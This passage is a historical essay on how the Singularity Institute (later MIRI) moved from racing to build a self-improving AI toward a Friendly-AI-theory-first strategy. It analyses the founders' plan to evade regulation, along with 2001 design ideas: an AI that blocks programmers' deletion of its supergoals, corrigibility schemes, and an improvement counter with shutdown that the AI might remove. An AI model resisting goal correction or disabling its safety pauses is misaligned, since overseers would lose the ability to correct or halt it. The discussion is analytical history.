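# Friendly AI first: how the Singularity Institute set and changed its strategy, 2000 to 2013

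## The founding plan: build a self-improving AI as soon as possible

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American nonprofit, on 27 July 2000. They meant to build a machine more intelligent than any human, and to do it quickly. Within about three years, Yudkowsky had come to think that someone had to work out how to make such a machine benevolent before anyone built it. In 2013 the organisation renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cut back its public outreach and put mathematics first. It now calls for a halt to projects like the one its founders planned.

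Yudkowsky was twenty when the institute was founded and had been writing about superhuman intelligence online since 1996, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, which Issa Rice began. Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, was a director. Sabine Atkins was then named Sabine Stoeckel.

The institute grew out of the Extropians mailing list and its offshoots. Ben Goertzel's *The Extropian Creed* (2000) described the Extropians as futurists, centred in California, who wanted to advance every kind of technology as fast as possible and get rid of governments. In April 1999 Yudkowsky set up a stricter offshoot for "Singularitarians", people who wanted to bring the Singularity about and not just talk about it. His announcement, *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999), asked for internet tycoons, science-fiction authors and AI researchers. It also ruled out most discussion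 of ethics and the question of whether a given future is desirable in principle. Yudkowsky called such questions legitimate but sent them back to the Extropians. By September he was asking that list how the Extropy and Foresight institutes had got started.

In its early years, the institute used *singularity* to mean the technological creation of intelligence greater than human. The sense comes from the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, whose *Technological Singularity* (1993) described the event as imminent. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is now the standard name for a machine able to reason across domains as humans do. A *seed AI* starts below human level and is built to improve its own design repeatedly, so that each version is better than the last at making the next one. A *hard takeoff* occurs if that process takes a machine from modest ability to far beyond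 human ability in a very short time. *Friendly AI* is Yudkowsky's name for an AI whose goals are benevolent and stay so as it modifies itself, an idea he developed at length in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001).

### The Plan to Singularity

On 1 January 2000, seven months before the institute existed, Yudkowsky posted *The Plan to Singularity* to three mailing lists. The long document combines an engineering roadmap with a fundraising strategy and proposes a "Singularity Institute" to pay for the work.

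Yudkowsky believed that a mind was too complex for any single project with realistic funding to build. He expected a lone team to use up its money writing and debugging basic tools, so he wanted to spread the labour over as many people as possible, in roughly four stages.

The first was an open-source architecture called Aicore. It would supply general machinery for goals, causes and analogies, and outside programmers would write modules for particular domains such as chess, stock control or source code. Each module would let the program represent things in its domain, notice simple facts about them, understand how those facts related to a goal, and invent designs that met the goal. Aicore was modeled on Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that had produced new results in game-playing and chip design. Yudkowsky considered Eurisko the only serious attempt anyone had made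 to build an artificial mind.

The plan also included a new programming language, Flare. A Flare program, its data and its running state would all be stored as XML, a text format for labelled data, so that a person or an AI could attach notes to any part of the program. Python would have been enough for early versions of Aicore, but Yudkowsky wanted to start with Flare because it was easier, he could hand it to somebody else, and a working language would bring in programmers and credibility. At this point Flare consisted of about half a megabyte of private notes, and he apologised for the "aggravated vaporware".

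In the third stage, businesses would take over much of the cost. The AI would make software cheaper by finding bugs, translating code between languages and eventually writing routine code. Firms would adopt it to save money, and their programmers and computers would improve it further. This stage would advance the larger plan by producing a compiler that understood programs well enough to rewrite any of them efficiently, including its own source code.

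A dedicated team would assemble the seed AI only after that. If the hardware in the institute's basement was too weak, they would quietly rent the best supercomputers available for a few days, at a cost of "a couple of million bucks". Yudkowsky expected the AI to pass human level quickly. Once it could program as well as a person, it could redesign itself to think better, which would make it a better programmer. Human brains had evolved without this feedback loop, so he saw no reason for the AI's progress to level off at human intelligence. After surpassing humans, the AI would develop molecular nanotechnology within hours or weeks and use it to disable nuclear weapons and stop riots.

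He set the target at 2010, with 2005 preferable. The earlier date hardly fit his own schedule, and he conceded that his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt was a touch unrealistic. He hoped to release a first version of Flare within a year and have Aicore doing something impressive in two or three, and he did not realistically expect many users before the fourth year. That left six years for everything else. His budget was equally rough. He estimated that the project would need about $100,000 to start, $300,000 to be sure of lasting three years, and between $100 million and $1 billion or more to be confident of finishing.

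The plan describes government almost entirely as an obstacle. Yudkowsky wanted supporters to oppose attempts to regulate AI, and to evade any regulation that passed. He suggested keeping copies of the work offshore, being ready to move the project to Australia or China, and having the means to continue anonymously if a ban came. He had already dropped the idea of running the final program across thousands of home computers, mainly because it would attract legislators and protesters.

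He planned to address programmers and Silicon Valley donors first, and the general public only when publicity became unavoidable. He thought that if they could finish the project without it becoming a political issue, "maybe we should." Introductory material could leave out the alarming parts, but he ruled out anything a reader would later recognise as a lie. He thought the AI's engineers should make the decisions about its goals, rather than the institute's own board or a worldwide vote.

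People on the lists disagreed about regulation. In a September 1999 post, *Principle of Nonsuppression*, Yudkowsky had argued that trying to suppress a dangerous technology "only inflicts more damage". Someone replied under the same heading that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons had been a great idea, and that without it "we probably wouldn't be here right now". This is a counterexample to the principle as Yudkowsky stated it, but it is less effective against the weaker claim that software is much harder to contain than uranium.

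### The argument for speed

Yudkowsky called his method of choosing between plans "navigation". In substance it is expected value. For each action, list the possible futures, multiply the probability of each by its value, and add up:

value of action A = sum over futures F of P(F given A) × V(F)

In his example, one action has a 30% chance of leading to nanotechnological war and a 50% chance of leading to the Singularity. For another action, the chances are 20% and 45%. If the Singularity has value S, a war has value −L and every other future has value zero, the second action is better whenever L is more than half of S. He admitted that he never did the arithmetic. He took from the example the rule of thumb that an effort's importance depends on how much it shifts the probabilities, which is why a tiny organisation could think its work worthwhile.

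The case for building a seed AI as fast as possible then rests on four premises.

1. *Nanotechnology may destroy humanity first.* Machines that build with single molecules would make weapons without the features that had kept nuclear war from happening. Yudkowsky's forecast, if nobody intervened, was that such weapons would destroy the world.
2. *AI is the most reachable route to greater intelligence.* Copying a human brain into a computer, or re-engineering living brains, would be harder to speed up with money and effort.
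3. *A small group can change the date.* With the right architecture, a few people could set off growth like that of the early web.
4. *Greater intelligence brings greater morality.* A mind far smarter than ours would also see better than we do what is worth doing, and would do it.

The first premise had less support than its place in the argument suggests. Yudkowsky wrote that he found it difficult to picture exactly how the descent into war would happen, and that he could find no account of the stages nanotechnology would pass through. He gave nanotechnology an even chance of arriving by 2010, but it had not arrived by then.

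His own dates also complicate the second. He estimated when each technology would arrive if progress continued and none of the others came first. He put AI at 2020 and brain uploading at 2040, but he also put a headband linking brain and computer at 2020, and adults re-engineered for greater rationality at 2015. AI's advantage was that he thought it easy to invest in and accelerate.

The plan therefore depended heavily on the third premise. AI was expected in 2020 and nanotechnology in 2010, so the plan had to bring AI forward by at least ten years. Yudkowsky's evidence was the speed of the web's growth, the success of open-source projects such as Linux, and his view that Eurisko was the only real precedent, which meant there was no long record of failure to explain. A sceptic could reply that, because only one person had tried, nobody knew how hard the task was.

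For the fourth premise, Yudkowsky had gone beyond the intuition that smarter beings are better behaved and tried to prove that building a superintelligence was right whatever the truth about ethics. As he later described the argument in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, if there is a true morality, a superintelligence will discover it and act on it, so we should build one. If there is none, then nothing has any value, including the world as it stands, and we lose nothing by building one. An early version appears in a December 1996 post in the thread *Re: Singularity-worship*. There, the argument is that humans cannot work out the meaning of life, so their interim goal should be to "find the Meaning via Singularity", and that a greater mind that questioned all its goals would reason the same way.

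The argument is valid if one accepts both halves. The second half requires very little, because if its supposition is true, there is nothing left to lose. The first half assumes that a superintelligence would both discover the moral truth and be motivated by it, an assumption Yudkowsky gave up soon afterwards.

The plan depended less on the moral premise than one might think, so long as the nanotechnology premise held. In *Re: purpose of AIs* (December 1999), Yudkowsky wrote that nobody really knows what comes after superhuman AI, but that it is "probably better than sticking with human minds until we manage to blow ourselves up". He was choosing an unknown outcome over a bad one he thought likely, which didn't require proof that the unknown one would be good. He still cared about the machine's goals, and wanted the later versions of Aicore to have a safe goal system with nearly all the precautions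 of a real AI. The moral premise let him treat goals as one engineering feature among many, and write that we can't be picky "about what kind of Singularity we get".

### The first revision

The strategy changed within weeks of the founding. According to Timelines, Yudkowsky marked large parts of the plan obsolete on 1 September 2000. In a notice at the top, he wrote that the AI industry might be unnecessary, that the institute did not currently plan to use open-source development, and that the whole sequence of technologies had been reduced to three stages of a seed AI, which a private research team would design.

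The plan changed because a new design persuaded Yudkowsky that a seed AI might take far fewer resources than he had supposed. He had been writing the design, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, since 1998, and he published a new version in May 2000. His announcement, *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* (2000), declared that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived". In January he had considered a mind too complex for any one project, but by September he thought one private team might manage it, with the old plan as a fallback if the problem proved harder.

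In the meantime he had written a longer design document and found it convincing, but no program had run and no experiment had produced a result. The document was weak evidence for so large a revision, though the January estimate had no better basis.

The revision changed the means but not the goal or any of the four premises. The AI still had to be built before nanotechnology arrived, and a cheaper seed AI made it, if anything, more plausible that a small group could do this in time. The notice does not mention that choosing a private team gave up some of the protection that open source offered. Under the January plan, open source would have let the engineers take the code and start a new institute if the board interfered with the AI. In 1999 Yudkowsky had also listed, among the harms of suppressing AI, that a secret project would escape public supervision and error correction.

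The institute formally launched development of the Flare language in July 2001 under Dmitriy Myshkin and cancelled it in 2003, after the plan that had called for the language had ended.

### What the founders were aiming at

MIRI's later descriptions of its original goal differ from the purpose stated on its tax return for 2000. In a strategy update, MIRI (2024) described the goal as reaching smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence entails greater morality. MIRI's history page similarly refers to "accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI". Timelines, however, quotes the purpose on the 2000 return as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and dates that mission to the day of the founding.

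The return doesn't show that the institute used this wording that early. It was a Form 990-EZ, a short form for small charities, and the IRS's *Instructions for Form 990 and Form 990-EZ* (2000) make eligibility depend partly on total assets at the end of the year, so the institute most likely filed it in 2001 or later. By then Friendly AI was already part of its work. In April 2001, announcing the institute's tax-exempt status, Yudkowsky (2001) listed "goal architectures for benevolence" among its subjects of study and said its long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity" through a seed AI.

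What the founders wrote in the summer of 2000 is better evidence of their aims at the time. When a member of the Extropians list asked whether the institute was there to do research or to exercise a belief system, Yudkowsky answered, "Neither. We're here to build the superintelligence." He added that time was valuable. Brian Atkins (2000), signing as director, quoted the exchange on 3 September in *Re: Simplify! A modest proposal*. This supports MIRI's account of the founding aim, though "accelerating progress" understates it, since the founders intended to build the superintelligence themselves. The tax return shows that Friendliness had entered the official purpose early, probably by 2001, but not that anyone yet thought it had to come first.

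## Why Friendliness had to come before AGI

By 2001 Friendliness was part of the institute's official purpose, but that purpose set no deadline for the work. One possible deadline is the takeoff, when a seed AI improves itself beyond human control. The AI must have a benevolent goal system before then, because nobody could correct it afterwards. A project can meet that deadline while writing the AI and its safeguards together. The theory-first rule sets a much earlier deadline by requiring someone to solve Friendliness theory before anyone builds AGI.

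Yudkowsky came to these two claims at different times, though people often merge them. He argued for the takeoff deadline in *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001 and reached the theory-first rule around the end of 2002.

The 2001 document began in September 2000, when Yudkowsky took a break from his seed AI design to write what he called a "small subpaper" (Yudkowsky 2001, *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*). Eight months later it ran to 740 kilobytes, more than twice the length of the rest of the design. The institute released the finished version in June 2001 and used it as the background for a short set of guidelines for other AI projects.

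### Goals the AI can correct

Yudkowsky assumed that the programmers would make mistakes, perhaps including fundamental philosophical ones. He therefore devoted most of the design to how an AI could recover from having the wrong values, and little to what it should value. He provisionally proposed that it respect individual choice by fulfilling people's requests and not causing anyone pain, death or alteration against their will.

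A *supergoal* is something the AI pursues for its own sake. A *subgoal* is something it pursues only because it predicts that doing so will serve a supergoal. Subgoals are easy to correct. If the AI fulfils user requests because doing so is 98% likely to serve its supergoal, and it then finds a kind of request that doesn't, it stops fulfilling that kind. Supergoals can't be corrected this way because the AI doesn't pursue them to serve another goal. Suppose an AI has three supergoals and the programmers try to delete one. It predicts that a future version with all three will achieve all three, and that a version with two will achieve only two. The deletion is a loss by the AI's present goals, so the AI blocks it.

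Yudkowsky's remedy was *external reference semantics*, in which the AI's supergoal is whatever "Friendliness" actually refers to, and the description in its memory is only its best current hypothesis. The AI treats what the programmers type as evidence about the goal, just as a thermometer reading is evidence about the temperature.

In his example of a wrong goal, a programmer types "Love thy mommy and daddy" and the AI takes this to mean turning the universe into copies of the programmer. When the programmer objects, an AI with a fixed goal has no reason to listen, because revising the goal would lead to fewer copies.

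An AI with external reference semantics treats the objection as data. Say it was 90% confident that making copies was Friendly. Yudkowsky's illustrative figures elsewhere in the document suppose that programmers condemn a bad goal 90% of the time and a good one 0.01% of the time. Then:

P(goal is wrong, given the objection) = (0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.999

Carrying on now has about one chance in a thousand of serving the real goal, so the AI drops the plan.

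The same reasoning gives the AI a motive to keep the programmers around. If a plan is 90% likely to fit the description, and the description is 90% likely to be right, the plan has an 81% chance of being Friendly. In most decisions the doubt about the description affects every option equally and cancels out, but not when one option would cut the AI off from further information about Friendliness.

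Simpler fixes fail in the example. If the AI's supergoal is the programmer's satisfaction, it rewires the programmer's brain. If it accepts corrections but acts at once, it has already converted the American Midwest by the time a correction arrives. The version that works has also learned that a ten-second delay for checking is much less harmful than a mistake.

All of this depends on the AI believing that its programmers know what Friendliness is, and the programmers typed in that belief themselves. Yudkowsky acknowledged that this was circular. If the AI had independent grounds for a 0.2% suspicion that its programmers overstate everything, nothing they typed could raise its confidence above 99.8%. If it caught them in a deliberate lie about something basic, nearly everything they had told it might lose its support.

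Yudkowsky added two layers to deal with this. A *shaper* is anything that produces moral conclusions in a mind, from a principle such as equality to the habit of demanding a reason for exceptions. For example, most of us would refuse to give half weight to requests from people whose surnames begin with P, because we can see no reason for it. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to absorb the network of shapers behind human judgements as well as the judgements themselves, so that it could repair conclusions the programmers had reached badly. If they approved of something because of a sound principle and a false belief, the AI could keep the principle, correct the belief and work out the answer again.

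*Causal validity semantics* applies the same idea to the AI's own construction. The AI treats its code and goals as the result of a chain of causes that began with its makers' intentions. It treats anything that caused a departure from those intentions as damage, whether a typing error or a badly conceived goal system. The programmers could even tell the AI that giving it causal validity semantics had been a mistake, and it would have grounds for rewriting itself.

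The chain needs a valid starting point, but Yudkowsky could not supply one. He settled for a system that evaluates each principle using the whole set, and admitted to being "slightly shaky" about what should happen if no objective morality exists. He concluded that such an AI could handle any moral problem a human could, but he called this conclusion "very tentative", and nobody had built any part of the system.

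### Safeguards in step with the AI

Yudkowsky tied each safeguard to the ability that would make its absence dangerous.

| Safeguard | Needed once the AI can |
|---|---|
| Improvements counter | improve itself repeatedly, however primitive it is |
| External reference semantics | resist changes to its goals, or work out that resisting would serve them |
| Basic knowledge of shapers | make decisions that depend on where the programmers' moral knowledge comes from |
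| Causal validity semantics | understand its own architecture, or conceive that its makers were fundamentally wrong |
| Full, tested shaper network | reason with real generality |

He advised commercial projects to install each structure one step before they needed it. He thought the institute, which was deliberately aiming at a takeoff, should work two or more steps ahead.

This schedule could slip, because the point at which a hard takeoff becomes possible depends on computing power and on how well the AI rewrites its own code, not on how much it has learned about morality. Yudkowsky's answer was a *controlled ascent*, a pause in which the programmers catch up. In his example, a system normally makes 1,000 improvements a day. After 50,000 improvements without a programmer's approval, it stops seeking more and calls for help. At 51,000, it saves its state and shuts down.

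An AI that could read its own code might remove a pause it saw no point in. The programmers would have to give it a reason to keep the pause, which is that too much improvement without outside guidance may lead away from Friendliness. In his illustration, the value of further growth falls from +1,000 to −100 at the first threshold and to −10,000 at the second.

The counter measured the number of improvements and not their size, and it would miss an AI that reached general intelligence within the first 50,000. The pause also had to be short, or a careless rival would get ahead.

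These instructions are for people building an AI. Yudkowsky expected Friendliness to take less than a tenth of the programming effort of the rest of the system. He thought that a Friendliness supergoal, external reference semantics and a counter linked to a shutdown would give an AI a "nonzero chance" of getting through a takeoff safely, even if the takeoff started tomorrow. He wanted Friendly AI to arrive shortly after computers became powerful enough for AI, and he expected to be lead researcher when the institute started coding. He expected his theory to become more trustworthy once people were building research systems with it.

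*Creating Friendly AI* therefore makes the takeoff claim but not the theory-first claim. The staged approach was also there from the start, because the April draft's table of contents already has entries for when Friendliness becomes necessary and for controlled ascent.

### The change of mind

The first premise of the founding plan that Yudkowsky abandoned was that greater intelligence brings greater morality. In the 2001 document he wrote that he had spent a year or two relying entirely on the possibility of an objective morality. He stopped when he realised that a mind might need some starting content to find even an objective morality. He could then also accept that there might be no objective morality, and that some outcomes would still be worth preferring. This account is better evidence than his later essays because he wrote it at the time. The change made the AI's goals a design problem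 but did not slow him down.

In late 2002, Yudkowsky stopped believing that going ahead with incomplete knowledge was a reasonable risk. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), one of several essays about his early mistakes, he described realizing what his 1997 AI proposals would have done if anyone had built them, and credited this to an "insight into optimization". Optimization is a search through a large space of possibilities for the few that meet some criterion, and he had come to see the outcomes people would want as a very small target in that space.

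His case for speed had already allowed for the chance of a fundamental mistake. He now thought that allowance was worthless, because he couldn't work out the penalty for his ignorance without knowing the rules. In terms of the founding plan's expected-value formula, he had been using probabilities he had no way to estimate. He gave up the calculation and set a condition instead: "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe."

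More safeguards of the same kind would not have fixed the 2001 design. The existing ones could repair many programmer errors, but only if the AI already had workable notions of "error", "valid" and "what the programmers intended", and new ones would have depended on the same notions.

The essay is a recollection from six years later, and the mailing lists support part of it. In a post of 10 May 2003, Yudkowsky called *Creating Friendly AI* "confessedly incomplete". He wrote that a working theory had to consist entirely of things that physically exist, information reaching the AI's senses, and computations the AI knows how to perform. He also said that no guidelines he could write would make a project safe unless the researcher understood enough to have written them independently. Two years earlier he had been recommending guidelines to commercial projects, so the post confirms that his standard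 had risen. But he did not say there that all coding must wait, and the post cannot confirm that he had a sudden realisation the previous winter.

Some of the old strategy survived, in that Yudkowsky still considered AI the practical route. In a message of 9 December 2002, quoted by a commenter on the 2008 essay, he said he would welcome work on enhancing human intelligence, but that too few people would support it and "Moore's Law goes on ticking".

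Yudkowsky is also a little hard on his earlier self in the essay. In the 2001 document, he had called for "zero nonrecoverable errors" and taken humanity's whole future to be at stake. He explains that he had accepted the possibility of failure as an argument without feeling that it could happen, which archival records can't confirm or refute.

Accounts of the turn give different dates because they refer to different events. The moral premise had been abandoned by the spring of 2001. Yudkowsky says he privately decided to stop in late 2002, and his posts reflect the new standard by 2003. The 2005 date probably refers to the organisation's move to Silicon Valley that year rather than to a change in the argument.

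### Hibbard's objection

Yudkowsky's May 2003 post was a reply to Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. The day before, in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) had argued that the institute's analysis left out politics. He wrote that the most powerful AIs would run on machines costing billions, and that the companies and governments that owned the machines would choose profit and power as the AIs' values. Researchers with better intentions would sell their ideas or have them seized. He argued that only a public movement could force the owners to protect everyone else, through regulation and an agency to monitor AI development.

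The 2001 document had dismissed regulation, arguing that nobody could write a law that would both guarantee a Friendly AI and let a court verify compliance. It relied instead on the most advanced projects having the most capable researchers.

Yudkowsky now answered that "there is nothing to fight over". He saw the danger as people destroying the world by accident. He argued that anyone who could reliably give an AI a chosen set of values could also give it values representative of humanity, and that anyone scheming to give it selfish values almost certainly lacked the understanding to give it any values at all. He thought Hibbard pictured AIs as tools that improve gradually and at about the same rate for everybody, with designs an official could inspect for safety. If AI were like that, he conceded, he might dismiss the matter as ordinary politics.

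The dispute therefore depends largely on whether there would be a hard takeoff. Even if there would be, the reply does not settle Hibbard's question of who would choose the values once somebody had solved the technical problem. Yudkowsky answered that he found it hard to believe anyone capable of mastering the art would use it for something "so small and mean". This assumption about programmers was similar to one he had already given up about machines, that intelligence would make them good.

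Hibbard's technical criticisms did more damage. The guidelines left terms such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" undefined. The final definition of Friendliness depended on what human minds have in common, so an AI would have to analyse most of humanity before it knew its own goal. Until then, something else would have to guide it. Yudkowsky agreed that the theory was unfinished without an account of how to teach the AI. In the meantime, he said, a young AI should stay out of the real world, and if it had to act, it might as well do what the programmer told it.

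In 2004 Yudkowsky gave a fuller answer to Hibbard's question about whose values would count. He proposed *coherent extrapolated volition*, meaning that the AI should do what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better, where those improved wishes agree. The idea extends the 2001 attempt to build on what humans share. It also fits his remark to Hibbard that neither a person nor a civilisation should impose its morality on the next billion years. The hope is that people would disagree much less if they were better informed, but nobody has shown that they would. The proposal also did not explain how to make an AI pursue such a goal, or how to keep it pursuing that goal while rewriting itself. The problem of self-rewriting later led MIRI to the Löbian obstacle.

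### The theory-first rule as an argument

The rule rests on four premises.

1. An AGI built without a sound theory of its goals will almost certainly be disastrous.
2. Nobody will get a second attempt.
3. Partial understanding gives little protection.
4. Someone can finish the theory before others build AGI without it.

The first three support not building yet. The fourth is needed if working on the theory is to do any good.

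The argument for the first premise is that human values are complicated, and an AI will not acquire by chance whatever its builders leave out. This shows that most possible goal systems would be bad for us. It is weaker evidence about the goal systems engineers would build, because engineers don't choose at random and can test as they go. In 2008 there was no AGI to examine, and both sides had only thought experiments as evidence.

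The second premise depends on a hard takeoff. If AI improved slowly, engineers could learn from failures, as they do with aircraft. In 2001 Yudkowsky gave two reasons for assuming a hard takeoff. He thought it the most likely course, and it was the cautious assumption, as when a bridge designer plans for ten times the expected traffic. The second is a good reason to prepare for a hard takeoff, but it is not evidence that one will happen.

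In the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Vladimir Nesov defended the third premise in a reply that Yudkowsky endorsed. Nesov wrote that if you have 100 bits of a 150-bit key, finding ten more at the last minute doesn't help. The chance of guessing the rest rises from about one in 10^15 to one in 10^12, which is still too small to matter.

The arithmetic is right, but the comparison assumes that Friendliness is all or nothing, and some of the 2001 safeguards were not. An automatic pause, for example, could give programmers time to find a mistake even if the theory of shapers was wrong. Nesov allowed that a plan *known* to have a 1% chance of success would count as a Friendly design, and would be worth using if disaster was otherwise 99.9% certain. On this reading, builders need to know their chances of success but don't need to be certain of it.

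### Would the theory come too late?

Shane Legg, an AI researcher who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, attacked the fourth premise. He thought that anyone trying to solve Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. He also expected the theory to take longer than the first powerful AGI, and so to arrive too late to matter. Nesov and Yudkowsky answered him by name under the 2008 essay.

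Yudkowsky replied that Friendliness research already was AGI research, with the unstable designs ruled out, and that doing the right thing was not a module to add later. This partly answers the worry about missing things, but as Legg pointed out, it makes the worry about time worse, because a small group was attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods. Legg thought a machine that would probably kill us was better than one that almost certainly would, so he preferred to make the first powerful AGI as safe as possible, whoever built it.

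Nesov saw no point in reaching AGI sooner without knowing that the plan would lead to a good outcome. Yudkowsky said that the problem was pass or fail, and that researchers who kept watching their rivals would never see what solving it required. His remaining hope was that anyone clever enough to build AGI would also see the danger. He said he was generalising from "one data point", himself. A commenter replied that very able people, such as oil executives, sometimes accept large risks to others, and that institutions can push their members into doing so.

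Yudkowsky had argued much of Legg's case himself in 2001. He said that growing computing power makes AI easier to build without making Friendliness any easier, so delay favours careless developers. He did not refute this argument in his 2008 replies.

Legg has been right about the timing. No one has produced the theory Yudkowsky wanted, and large companies have built increasingly general AI systems without it. They did this by training neural networks, not by writing the kind of explicit goal system he designed in 2001. That counts against the fourth premise but does not affect the other three. If those three are true and the theory cannot arrive in time, nobody should build AGI for now, which is close to what MIRI argues today.

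## Whether the institute should build the AI itself

The theory-first rule changed the order of the institute's work, but the institute still planned to build the AI itself. In a video that appeared online in 2011, Yudkowsky described his job as working out how to build a Friendly AI and then building one. He explained, "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us." Someone mentioned the video in a comment on Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), which reconsidered whether this had ever been a good plan.

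The mission statements on the institute's tax filings, which Timelines collects, are less direct.

| In use | What the institute would make | What else it would do |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" | Nothing stated |
| 2007–2009 | "safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence" | Support research and foster a research community |
| 2010–2012 | "the theory and particulars of safe self-improving Artificial Intelligence" | The same, and improve humanity's chances of surviving new technology |
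| 2013–2015 | "as necessary", an intelligence "with humane, stable goals" | Research, raise awareness and give advice |

By 2010 the institute described its product in its filings as a theory and no longer as an AI. Nobody in the discussion knew when the video was recorded, so it could predate that wording. But according to the institute's executive director, Yudkowsky was still talking in 2013 about building the AI, so the filings are a poor guide to what he intended.

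### Recruiting the builders

The institute needed people before it could build anything. In April 2003 Yudkowsky told a mailing list that the institute was looking for an executive director and "extremely bright programmers". He hoped to attract the programmers by writing a book on rationality. The book presumably became the Sequences, a long series of essays that he published on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog that the economist Robin Hanson started. In February 2009 he used the essays as the first material for a new community site, LessWrong, and he finished the series that April.

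That year the institute called LessWrong a key venue for recruitment. Many people in its new Visiting Fellows Program had first heard of the institute there. Those involved later disagreed about the program's purpose. One recalled that it was mainly meant to develop people for useful roles, including replacing the existing managers. Another replied that the scoring system gave points for LessWrong karma and conference papers, but none for rising to a management role.

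The Singularity Summits, annual conferences that began at Stanford in 2006, were for a wider audience. The investor Peter Thiel had matched $100,000 of donations the previous winter and remained an important funder until 2015. In an exchange that GiveWell (2011) published, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also became a donor, defended the Summit as a place to discuss and spread the institute's ideas.

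The outreach brought in money and readers, but it did not produce a team writing an AI. Yudkowsky later mentioned one year when he dropped everything else to work on Friendly AI with a single collaborator.

The only AGI codebase the institute backed came from outside the organization. Ben Goertzel, who ran the AI company Novamente and had founded a series of AGI conferences, became the institute's director of research in 2007. OpenCog, an open-source AGI project, started in 2008 with a grant from the institute and code and designs from Novamente. Google's Summer of Code paid for eleven OpenCog interns. Goertzel never directed any of the institute's other research. The institute's support for OpenCog faded after its executive director, Tyler Emerson, left in early 2009, and Goertzel gave up his title in 2010.

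OpenCog was an attempt to build general intelligence without a finished Friendliness theory, which is hard to reconcile with the theory-first rule. Goertzel expected the theory to come from studying early systems. Under Emerson, the organisation and its chief theorist apparently followed different strategies.

According to an AI-generated history that a commenter posted under *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, the institute's 2011 strategic plan had three core strategies: solving open problems in Friendly AI theory, mobilising more people and money, and improving the organisation. Building an AI was not one of them, though it was still Yudkowsky's eventual aim.

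### Theory without experiments

By October 2010, supporters of the institute were telling Goertzel that they hoped OpenCog would fail, so that it would not kill everybody. He replied in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010). The scary idea was that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably wipe out humanity, which was close to the first premise of the theory-first rule. Goertzel could not find a clear argument for this, so he put one together from things he had heard and read. It combined the familiar premises about fragile human values and a hard takeoff with the claim that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans.

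He found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible and doubted the rest. Human values had changed many times and seemed robust to him. He thought a hard takeoff was very unlikely until an AGI had obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that point to be fairly gradual. He also doubted that anyone could prove a practical AGI safe. Such a proof would depend on current physics and on a precise definition of safety, and he suspected that high intelligence on realistic hardware required some unpredictability.

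Goertzel wanted to build artificial toddlers, robot butlers and video-game characters, study their ethics as well as their intelligence, and develop a theory from the results. Humanity could then decide whether to continue, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over everyone.

His answer on fragile values doesn't address the institute's main worry, that programmers would fail to specify even roughly human values. His point about timing is stronger. If a takeoff can only follow a visibly human-level AGI, there is time to experiment first. AI companies have since worked in roughly the order he recommended, building systems and then studying how they behave, but the collective decision that was meant to follow has not been made.

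Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought the institute's approach would be dangerous even if its theoretical work was excellent. In 2010 he had written on GiveWell's blog that AI risk deserved serious discussion but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors. In May 2012 he explained the danger at length. He imagined that the institute had a formal argument for its AI's Friendliness and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked it. If the institute then switched on this goal-maximising AI, he put the chance of disaster above 90%. The programmers might have formalised their values wrongly, or formalised them correctly but overlooked something catastrophic in the values themselves. The AI might also have a faulty model of the world that showed up only after it had changed a great deal.

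He admitted that he had no tight argument for this estimate, but he supported it with a comment by Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has worked on cryptography. Cryptographers have spent decades learning to prove that systems are secure, and some of their proofs still turn out to be wrong or to formalise the wrong idea of security. Proving that an AGI was Friendly looked harder, and researchers would not have decades to practise.

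Luke Muehlhauser, by then the institute's executive director, accepted most of this in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012). He added that the project could also fail because the AI's values might change for the worse when it revised its basic picture of what exists, or because the best researchers alive might not be clever enough. But he thought not trying would be worse, because an unfriendly AI would almost certainly come first. This is a good argument for doing the research, but it justifies switching the AI on only if the builders can tell that doing so is safer than waiting. Karnofsky doubted that anyone could know this without experiments.

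Wei Dai's *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* (2013) put the same problem in terms of philosophy. An AI's designers would have to make many philosophical assumptions, and the AI might then make some of them permanent. Yet philosophers had fully solved almost none of their significant problems. Carl Shulman had argued that one purpose of a small team was to be able to abandon a design it couldn't show to be safe. Wei Dai asked why anyone should start on a design if they could already predict having to abandon it.

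Yudkowsky thought the answers to hard philosophical problems would probably fit on a page once the confusion was gone. He gave little weight to other philosophers' failures, because their methods were so unlike his. Wei Dai replied that he was worried that "you'll solve them incorrectly while thinking that you've solved them correctly", not that Yudkowsky would fail and waste his donors' money. Wei Dai's main example was metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what could make them true. Yudkowsky had often said he had solved it, and Wei Dai had written several posts explaining why he disagreed.

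Another participant thought builders could avoid most of these problems by making an AI that left people in control, or one that did what people would choose after thinking for longer. With the second kind, someone would still have to define what counted as thinking for longer.

### Tool AI

Karnofsky's alternative was to build tools. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to take it. He described a tool and an agent as programs with the same first step:

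1. Calculate which action A would maximise parameter P, given data D.
2. In a tool, display A with its likely consequences and some alternatives. In an agent, carry out A.

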